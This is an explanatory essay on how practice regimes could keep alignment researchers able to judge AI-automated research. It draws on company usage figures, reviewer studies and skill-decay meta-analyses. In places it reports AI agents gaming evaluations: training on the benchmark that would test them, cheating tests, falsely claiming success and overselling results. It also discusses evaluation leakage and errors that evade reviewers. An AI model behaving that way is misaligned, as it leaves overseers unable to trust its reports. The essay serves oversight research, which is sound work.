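# Practice regimes that keep alignment researchers doing hands-on research

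## What alignment researchers do and how much of it AI now does

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and check whether they do. They train models to be honest, search models for hidden flaws, and build tests to expose a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. They work at the companies that build the largest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and at universities, government institutes and nonprofits.

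Hands-on research means forming hypotheses, writing and debugging experiments, reading raw data and drawing conclusions. Until recently, alignment researchers did nearly all of this themselves. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running code and operating other software, now do a growing part of it. In automated alignment research, agents propose, run or write up the work while people direct or check it. This depends on people who can tell sound research from unsound, but it gives them less practice at research than they used to get.

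A practice regime makes people regularly practice a skill their daily work no longer requires. For example, pilots must practice handling engine failures in a simulator every few months. Several researchers have proposed similar regimes for AI research, but hardly anyone has tested one on alignment researchers.

### One project from question to conclusion

A hypothetical project illustrates the skills at stake. Coding assistants sometimes report that a program works when it does not, so a researcher wants to know whether extra training on honest reports would make a model deceive its users less.

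She first has to turn that wish into a question an experiment can answer. "Deception" is too vague, so she looks only for cases where the model has seen its code fail a test but its final report still leads the user to think the code passed. She leaves out cases where the model never ran the test, because there it is mistaken rather than deceptive. She also has to guess whether the answer would change what anyone does. If the company will use the honesty examples regardless of what she finds, she would do better to work on a different question.

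Next she designs the controls, the comparisons that rule out other explanations. The original model is the baseline. She also needs a model given the same amount of extra training on examples unrelated to honesty, because almost any further training shifts a model's behaviour a little. She includes tasks on which the code works, since a model that always reported failure would hide no failures but would be useless. Finally, she holds back some tasks that look nothing like the training examples, to test whether the honest reporting carries over.

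Then she writes and debugs the code: a training script, a program that gives each model several hundred programming tasks, and a grader, usually another language model, that labels each final report honest or false. The worst bugs do not cause a crash. For example, if a run breaks off before the model has written its report, the grader may mistakenly label the empty report honest, and the model whose runs break off most often will then look the most truthful. To find that bug, someone has to doubt a welcome result and know where to look. She then launches the runs and watches for signs of trouble.

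Suppose the original model and the retrained model each fail 400 tasks. The grader labels 120 of the original model's reports false (30 per cent) and 48 of the retrained model's (12 per cent). A researcher then reads a sample of 100 from the 352 retrained-model reports that the grader passed as honest, and finds 15 that omit the failed tests and say the implementation is complete. She finds two such reports in a sample of 100 that the grader passed from the original model. Scaled up, these samples suggest that the retrained model misled its user in about 48 + 0.15 × 352 ≈ 101 cases (25 per cent) and the original in about 120 + 0.02 × 280 ≈ 126 (31 per cent). Most of the apparent improvement came from a change in wording that the grader missed.

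To interpret the result, she compares the 25 per cent with the comparison model's rate after the same check, which is 27 per cent. With 400 tasks per model, chance alone would often produce a gap of three points, so this difference is no evidence that the honesty examples in particular had any effect. A supervisor who had looked only at the first chart would have approved the method. In her write-up, she reports the 12 per cent, explains why it is wrong, and lists the kinds of task her result does not cover.

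### Which of these steps agents now do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), a post about the company's own use of agents, divides research into six phases. These follow a taxonomy by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and they fit the imaginary project closely enough to compare the two.

| Step | Skill | Phase | Agents' part at OpenAI, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
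| Choosing the question | Making a worry measurable; judging what matters | Decide | High-level planning is a minimal fraction of agents' output |
| Designing controls | Thinking of rival explanations | Design | Use rose |
| Writing and debugging code | Programming; distrust of pleasing results | Build | Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since |
| Running the experiment | Noticing that a run has gone wrong | Run | Monitoring of runs rose notably |
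| Reading raw outputs; interpreting | Seeing what a score hides; weighing chance and alternatives | Analyze | Use rose; people still judge which results to pursue |
| Writing up | Stating what the result does not support | Communicate | Use rose |

The company measured these shares by how much text the agents produced. This is a crude guide to the importance of the work, because a one-line decision to drop a project can matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

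In the same post OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could plausibly take over the middle of the imaginary project, from the training script to the graded reports, once the researcher had decided on the question and the controls. It would still need supervision, since in the six months before the post people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

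OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstates the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output for each human day, since an agent can run for a day without producing anything useful.

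Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, while more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

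Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a definition of "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", with a human who supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. They note that this definition doesn't require the human to understand what he or she approves. In the imaginary project, a supervisor could approve the 12 per cent without understanding it, and the work would still count as supervised.

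Both sets of figures are self-reported by companies that sell the agents in question. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and it counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers". Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages.

A larger problem is that neither company gives a separate figure for alignment research, but Anthropic's figures for safety work allow a rough inference. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven work. If the AI-driven work is counted in the total, its share of computing power was about twice as high in safety as in research and development overall. So there is little reason to think that alignment research has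 stayed more manual than the rest, though safety is a wider category than alignment and computing power is not the same as labour.

In November an outside assessment came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, which had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, although fully autonomous contributions seemed likely to matter more soon. In informal polls, some staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

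METR's report has a serious gap because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show others how to go faster. He also noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The report thus supports the view that AI assists heavily under human direction, but it does not establish how closely people check the AI's work.

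### Lost contact with the work

Some employees of AI companies have described this change themselves. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that people in research are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. He wrote that researchers and engineers throughout the process depend more and more on models "even to perceive the world", and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read the first copy's output, and that people were still reading the code perhaps one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

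Nobody knows how typical these three people are. A researcher who no longer reads code has lost practice but may or may not have lost the skill, and Selsam's "will" is different from ability. The only measurement that Bodkin and colleagues add comes from public AI software projects, where the output of code has risen while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. That measurement concerns attention rather than skill, and it comes from outside the closed laboratories.

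Still, the volume of work makes the remarks easy to believe. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint reports that a monitoring system there flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. The system is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, not to check research, but these figures suggest how small a share of agents' raw output people could read.

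At the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs and that researchers will spend more of their time on hypotheses while AI runs the experiments, The Information reported. His forecast is reassuring if the two kinds of work can be cleanly separated. The imaginary project suggests that they may not be, since the researcher found what was wrong with the answer to her question by reading outputs, which is part of running experiments. Similarly, in work presented at the same conference, agents assigned to improve other models sometimes trained them on the benchmark that would later test them. A person who looked only at the final score would have mistaken this for progress.

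In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they must step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this observation to people who supervise AI agents. It is a position paper, and the claim that alignment researchers lose practice in the same way is still an inference from other kinds of work.

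Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because a tool did the work while they were learning. A researcher who spent years reading transcripts and can no longer spot an evasive report is deskilled. Some employees raised this risk in Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff. A recruit whose agents have summarised every transcript since her first day never acquired the skill. Practice that would restore the first researcher's skill might do little for the recruit, who also needs teaching.

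The practice regimes on offer differ in what they make people do.

- Reserved problems: a team sets some research problems aside for unaided work, meaning work without AI assistance in the skill that the team wants to keep.
- Reproduction and explanation: people obtain a share of AI results again, by rerunning the original code and data or by rebuilding the experiment, or they explain the results to independent auditors, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.
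- Rotation: staff who supervise agents return at intervals to running experiments themselves.
- Recurrent training: airlines and nuclear plants already require licensed operators to repeat training and tests at fixed intervals, much of it in simulators, and a laboratory could do the same with staged research failures.
- Blind auditing games: one team plants a flaw in a model and another team, not knowing what it is, tries to find it.

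## Does judging alignment research require the ability to do it?

Every practice regime takes time from researchers' other work, which is worthwhile only if people judge research worse once they can no longer do it. Many good film critics could not direct a film, so we need an argument that judging research depends on being able to do it.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge that work competently without being able to do it. *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006), which they wrote with two others, reports a test of Collins himself. He had spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time, without ever doing their research. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions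 about the field, and nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins.

So a person can learn to talk like a physicist without doing physics, but the test didn't check whether Collins could tell if a signal in detector data was real. He had also learned from people who did the work every day, and if agents take over most of alignment research, there will be fewer such people to learn from.

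### Why checking may be easier than doing

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this a very general principle and said that it holds for alignment research too. For example, anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve. Leike admits exceptions. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he pointed out that signing your name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature. But he maintained that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

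Checking research may be easier than doing it in two senses. It may take less time for someone who could have done the work, as when a programmer reads in five minutes a function that took a colleague an hour to write. Or it may take less skill, so that someone who could not have written the function can still check it. Researchers whose skills have lapsed need checking to take less skill, but most everyday experience of checking, such as refereeing a paper in one's own field, is evidence only that it takes less time.

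Leike later narrowed the claim by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts the distinction. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A computer can check some crisp tasks by itself, so the dispute about human judges is mostly about fuzzy ones.

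The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly optimistic that people can judge even many fuzzy research tasks. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. "Normal science", like most biology and physics, requires judgement about whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can test that judgement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of judging. His examples include experiments in which researchers hid an objective in a model to see whether auditing methods would find it. He adds that alignment researchers can experiment more freely than biologists, since they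 can look inside a model and rerun it at computer speed.

He is less hopeful about conceptual alignment research, which includes threat models, overall strategy and, in part, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

The scientists who gave normal science its good record were doing normal science at the time. Carlsmith starts from the idea that researchers will evaluate an AI's work as they would a colleague's, which assumes that they are still doing research. He doubts that a large team of casual online workers could assess new work in string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AIs debating the issues for them. His essay therefore supports the view that active researchers can judge AI output, but it does not settle how long they could do so after they stopped doing research.

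Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a physics textbook can still trust it because of its authors' reputation. A researcher who is losing the ability to follow AI output would have to rely more on judging the process, but evidence about the process is scarcer for AI systems. People usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they often lack that assurance about a model.

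Carlsmith proposes an experiment in which developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other specialities would try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If the physicists succeeded, they would have shown that they could direct and check work they could not do themselves.

### Why an ignorant client cannot check

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the position of the client in a well-known comic sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent, and the expert cannot get anyone in the room to see that this is impossible. A client who doesn't understand the work cannot say what he needs or tell a real expert from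 a confident fraud. Worst of all, he may not notice that the work has failed, and then he has no reason to try again.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of the plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, and none of the three notices that the answer isn't a forecast of how people will feel about the outcome.

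A reviewer replies beneath the essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who had solved alignment could never convince anyone else. This is a fair point, but it doesn't refute most of Wentworth's argument. The client in his example fails because he knows no geometry, and he could learn enough to see his mistake without learning to draw. Wentworth himself says partial understanding helps, and more of it helps more. His argument rules out an ignorant judge, but a judge with Collins's kind of expertise might do well enough.

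*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), a famous psychology paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, makes the stronger claim that doing and judging draw on the same skill. They tested students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they thought they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to write a correct sentence as to recognise one, so those who lack it cannot see their own mistakes.

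Other psychologists argue that much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Luck affects test scores, so the people with the lowest scores were unlucky on average, and their estimates of their own ability look too high even if they know themselves quite well. Most people also think they are better than average, which widens the gap at the bottom. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) gave 929 people an intelligence test, used methods designed to avoid these problems, and found little sign of the effect.

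This objection doesn't apply to a less famous part of the 1999 paper, because that part doesn't depend on how people rate themselves. Kruger and Dunning asked the best and worst performers in grammar to mark other students' tests, and the worst performers marked less accurately. However, marking a grammar test is nearly the same task as taking one, whereas designing an experiment may have less in common with noticing what is missing from someone else's.

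Someone who no longer reads code, and instead runs the program, fixes whatever looks wrong and runs it again, will catch errors that spoil a result more reliably than errors that improve one, because people look into disappointing numbers more readily than pleasing ones. Suppose agents try a hundred training methods, and a bug in the scoring program gives extra credit for long answers. The automatic tests pass because they check only that the program runs and saves its scores. The team adopts a method that makes answers longer and drops a better one that doesn't. Repeating this process would only produce longer answers, whereas someone who had read the scoring program might have found the bug on the first day.

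Agents can also make their work look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives one researcher's account of AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. The rates are presumably lower on ordinary tasks, but even then a judge who reads only the agent's summary has little protection.

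### Why reviewers may miss the errors that matter

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in automated alignment research will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They think this problem arises even if agents don't sabotage the research on purpose.

1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next, more capable model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.
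2. This assessment depends on fuzzy tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour in use. They must then combine many such results.
3. Agents learn these tasks from human feedback. Training discourages the errors that people notice. It does not discourage the errors that people miss, and it may reward them if they make the work more convincing.
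4. The errors that remain therefore resemble the ones that reviewers overlook, and they pass into the assessment.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the correction may come only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* states the third step more briefly: a process that selects strategies because they look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. The last step separates alignment from research on making models more capable. A team that wants a model to be better at mathematics can give it a mathematics test, but *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes researchers can safely observe.

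Combining results can lead to a wrong conclusion even when each paper is sound by its own standards. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about one in ten. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions because they share training data and parameters.

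Bowkis and colleagues give three more reasons for concern. Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. And future alignment methods may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

All this is reasoning about where errors should end up. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether reviewers miss more of agents' errors than of people's, but they suggest testing this by having an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and seeing which ones reviewers catch. One could also reply that people who keep checking the most important results will learn which mistakes agents tend to make and can instruct the agents accordingly. This only works for mistakes the checkers recognise, so it depends on how good they are.

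### Whether practice helps against unfamiliar errors

An invented example shows how training could change the reviewers' task. Suppose a body of AI research contains 100 errors of a familiar kind, such as missing comparisons, and 100 of an unfamiliar kind. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the familiar errors and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so they miss 100 in total. Training then removes the same percentage of each kind as reviewers caught, which leaves 20 familiar errors and 80 unfamiliar ones. Equally skilled reviewers now catch 16 of each kind and miss 68 in total. The research has half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 32 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent.

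If practice helps reviewers catch 90 per cent of familiar errors rather than 80 per cent, they miss 66 errors rather than 68, which is hardly worth the effort. If it instead helps them catch 40 per cent of unfamiliar errors rather than 20 per cent, they miss 52. The numbers are made up, but the example suggests that people should practise on the kinds of errors that agents make. A researcher who works alone on a reserved problem mostly sees her own mistakes. Reproducing AI results would expose her to agents' mistakes, and blind auditing games might too if the planted flaws were realistic.

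The two kinds of practice overlap, however. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, but one who has built such tests and read the transcripts knows that a model may see file names, and so has a fair chance of spotting the leak. Bowkis and colleagues also give a harder example, in which a model recognises a test from faint clues about who wrote it. Ordinary research practice would not teach a person to see those clues.

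Practice does little about the other problems. It cannot help people understand an incomprehensible argument, and it takes hours they could have spent on the backlog of AI research. It does have a side benefit when agents share blind spots, because the people who produce results by hand have different ones.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited expertise as only one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues mention training judges as one way to improve human feedback, but expect it to fall short.

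### How well active researchers catch errors

Practising researchers often miss mistakes in papers, which suggests that being able to do research is not enough to judge it well. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting mistakes in papers. For a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a review mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. None mentioned more than five, and 16 per cent mentioned none.

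Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial, *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). They put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers in turn to 607 *BMJ* reviewers, some of whom received training in between. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made only a small difference.

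These are measured results, but they come from medicine, and they may understate how well reviewers find errors. Some reviewers who had already decided to reject a paper probably stopped listing its faults. Reviewers also saw only the finished paper, and some errors are much easier to find in the data. The studies show that research experience does not guarantee good checking, but not whether it helps, because neither included a comparison group that had never done research or had given it up. The weak effect of training suggests that a short course may not keep supervisors good at checking research, although regular research gives much more practice than a short course.

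Alignment researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they had talked in pairs, counting only the judgements they felt strongly confident about. It isn't clear how much of this rise came from the discussion and how much from dropping uncertain judgements. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

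Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which the difference between the proposals was large. On these, the humans agreed with each other about 77 per cent of the time, while the best AI model matched the human choice 60 per cent of the time. So experienced researchers share some judgement that models lack, at least in the clearer cases, though their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

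*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges who know a question as well as anyone can. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is facing data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

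They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature and done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote up the failures as findings. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. One of the paper's authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated that study with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

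AI reviewers had also raised many of the human experts' objections to the drafts, but they listed fatal flaws among many minor ones without giving them enough weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. In these two cases, the human experts contributed mainly by identifying which objections were fatal. Their months of work on the same questions probably helped, but Kirgis and colleagues did not ask anyone without that experience to grade the papers for comparison.

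Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. The team, which includes Arvind Narayanan, discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But Kirgis and colleagues had reason to distrust the usual alternative, anonymous conference review. They cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

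The agents' errors were also fairly easy for these experts to see, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. These findings are somewhat reassuring for now, but they are little evidence about the future that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which training has already removed the obvious errors.

### Which skills a judge has to keep

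This evidence doesn't show that a judge must be able to carry out a whole project, nor does it compare active researchers with lapsed ones on the same AI work, a comparison that would settle the question. The table below is therefore an inference. For each skill in the example project, it shows whether checking the work uses that skill and whether a computer could do the check instead.

| Skill | Does a judge need to practise it? | Reason |
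|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question and making it precise | Probably | Researchers often disagree about proposals, and no program can settle who is right |
| Designing controls | Probably | To notice a missing comparison, a judge has to think of the rival explanation that it would test |
| Writing training scripts and managing computers | Probably not | Agents did this unaided for Kirgis and colleagues, and many failures stop the program |
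| Reading the code that produces a score | Yes | A bug that improves the result gives nobody a reason to look for it |
| Reading raw outputs | Yes | A score can hide errors that are plain in the transcripts |
| Interpreting and combining results | Yes | Bowkis and colleagues place some of the hardest errors to catch here |
| Drafting text and making charts | Probably not | A judge can edit a draft, provided that she can tell which claims go too far |

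David Africa, who helped grade one of the agents' papers, would put the most weight on the first row. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, so the main bottleneck is now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He wants the field to stop funding people mainly for their ability to implement experiments. If he is right, supervisors could let much of their technical skill lapse.

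But researchers may have learned to choose good questions by running experiments and seeing which ones led nowhere. A senior researcher could perhaps rely on that experience for years. A newcomer may need to learn the skills in the rows marked "probably not" in order to learn the rest.

Code is the other doubtful case. The table separates reading code from writing it, but the two skills may fade together, because people learn to read code largely by writing it and finding out why it doesn't work. Many managers of programmers try to keep up only their reading, which would save a supervisor a lot of time if it worked.

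## How fast complex skills fade without use

A supervisor who stopped running experiments a year ago may still judge them well, or she may have lost more skill than she realises. How often she should practise depends on how fast her skills fade. Psychologists have studied skill decay, the loss of skill through disuse, for more than a century. Most of their experiments concern typing, juggling, resuscitation and other tasks much simpler than research, so they are only a partial guide to designing a practice regime.

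### How psychologists measure skill decay

In a typical experiment, people learn a task and take a test at the end of training. They then go days or months without doing the task and take the test again. The drop in their scores is the amount of decay. Some experimenters also record how long people have to practise to regain their old score.

Experiments score people in seconds, errors or points, so anyone who wants to combine the results has to convert them to a common scale. The usual one is the effect size, d:

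d = (average score at the second test − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Suppose that newly trained programmers find on average 14 of 20 bugs planted in a program, with a standard deviation of 3, and that after six months without programming they find 11. Then d = (11 − 14) / 3 = −1. If scores follow a bell curve, a programmer with this loss would fall from the 50th percentile of the newly trained group to about the 16th. In a doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) calculates that the same loss takes someone from the 90th percentile to about the 61st.

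An effect size does not show whether the loss matters in practice. If the programmers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, a drop from 14 bugs to 13 would also give d = −1, but few employers would notice it.

People also get practice during the second test. Someone who putts ten golf balls after a year away may miss the first badly and do well with the rest, so her average will understate how much skill she had lost. In 122 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people appeared to have improved after more than a week without practice. Relearning during the test could explain some of these. Some people may also have worked more slowly to avoid errors, or practised between tests without the experimenters reporting it. All three would make decay look smaller than it is.

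### What the reviews of these experiments found

The best overall estimates come from three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) covers both physical and mental tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010; published with co-authors as a book chapter in 2013) covers only training relevant to workplaces. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) includes far more experiments, but only on skills that involve movement.

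| Review | Results combined | Change in performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | 178, after removing 11 outliers | −0.95 on average; −1.27 after more than a year |
| Wang | 111, from 35 manuscripts | −0.38 on average; between −0.24 and −0.84 for gaps longer than a day |
| Tatel and Ackerman | 1,344, from 457 reports | −0.08 per month for accuracy; −0.06 per month for speed and for mixed measures |

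A change of −1.27 would take an average trainee to about the 10th percentile of the newly trained group. The −1.27 comes from Arthur and colleagues' results table, but their abstract and discussion give −1.4. They also write that after a year people performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level, which seems to be a mistake. An effect size of −1.4 means that the average person now scores below about 92 per cent of people fresh from training, which is much worse than losing 8 per cent of one's skill. The estimate for gaps of more than a year comes from only three results.

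The losses Arthur and colleagues report do not grow steadily with time. They averaged −1.01 for gaps of one to seven days but only −0.65 for gaps of one to three months. Skills don't recover through longer disuse, so the experiments with short gaps must have differed in some other way, probably in their tasks. Several had people memorise nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis using only experiments on physical skills from the same years, the loss in accuracy within the first week shrank to −0.13. Wang also found no clear straight-line relationship between gap length and decay, though none of those experiments lasted beyond 180 days.

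Tatel had many more experiments to work with and could estimate a monthly rate of loss. For accuracy, the fitted line gives a loss of 0.48 standard deviations after three months, 0.72 after six and 1.18 after twelve. A person who left training at the 50th percentile would be at about the 32nd percentile after three months, the 24th after six and the 12th after a year. Tatel and Ackerman also found that, without use, people lost half of their gains from training in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen.

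These figures are averages over very different skills. In the dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the real variation in accuracy results and about 5 per cent in speed results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps lasted more than a year, and nearly half were shorter than a week. The straight line also cannot continue forever. It implies that people lose all their gains in accuracy soon after fifteen months, but some skills and much knowledge last for decades.

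### What makes a skill last longer

Arthur and colleagues found more decay in mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than in physical ones. The average changes were −1.15 and −0.75 standard deviations, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to about the 13th and 23rd, respectively. Wang found the most decay in tasks with moderate mental demands and few physical ones, and the least in tasks that were mostly physical. Airline pilots likewise retain their manual flying skills better than the thinking that goes with them. This suggests that research skills may be especially prone to decay, since they are almost entirely mental.

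Complex tasks seem to fade more slowly than simple ones. Tatel found this pattern most clearly in tests that combined speed and accuracy. Accuracy on real-world tasks, such as medical procedures, also declined more slowly than on tasks invented for the laboratory. This may be because people put more attention and effort into learning something difficult or useful. But real tasks are also more complex on average, so it is hard to tell whether complexity or being real is what matters.

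Psychologists also distinguish closed tasks, such as a pre-flight check, which have fixed steps and a definite end, from open tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem, which require continuous adjustment or have no set sequence. Earlier reviewers thought skill at closed tasks faded faster, and Wang agreed. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but most of the open tasks in their collection were mental and most of the closed ones were physical, which may explain the difference. Tatel found that skill at open tasks lasted better on mixed measures but not on accuracy. These findings give little reason to assume that research skills are safe from fading because research is open-ended.

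People do better when the second test resembles their training. Arthur and colleagues report an average change of −0.94 when the place and procedure stayed the same and −2.07 when either differed. Only four results came from differing conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the finding is a reason to practise on material like the work people will later have to judge. A researcher who debugs small scripts alone for a day each month may not be well prepared to find a bug in an agent's ten thousand lines of code.

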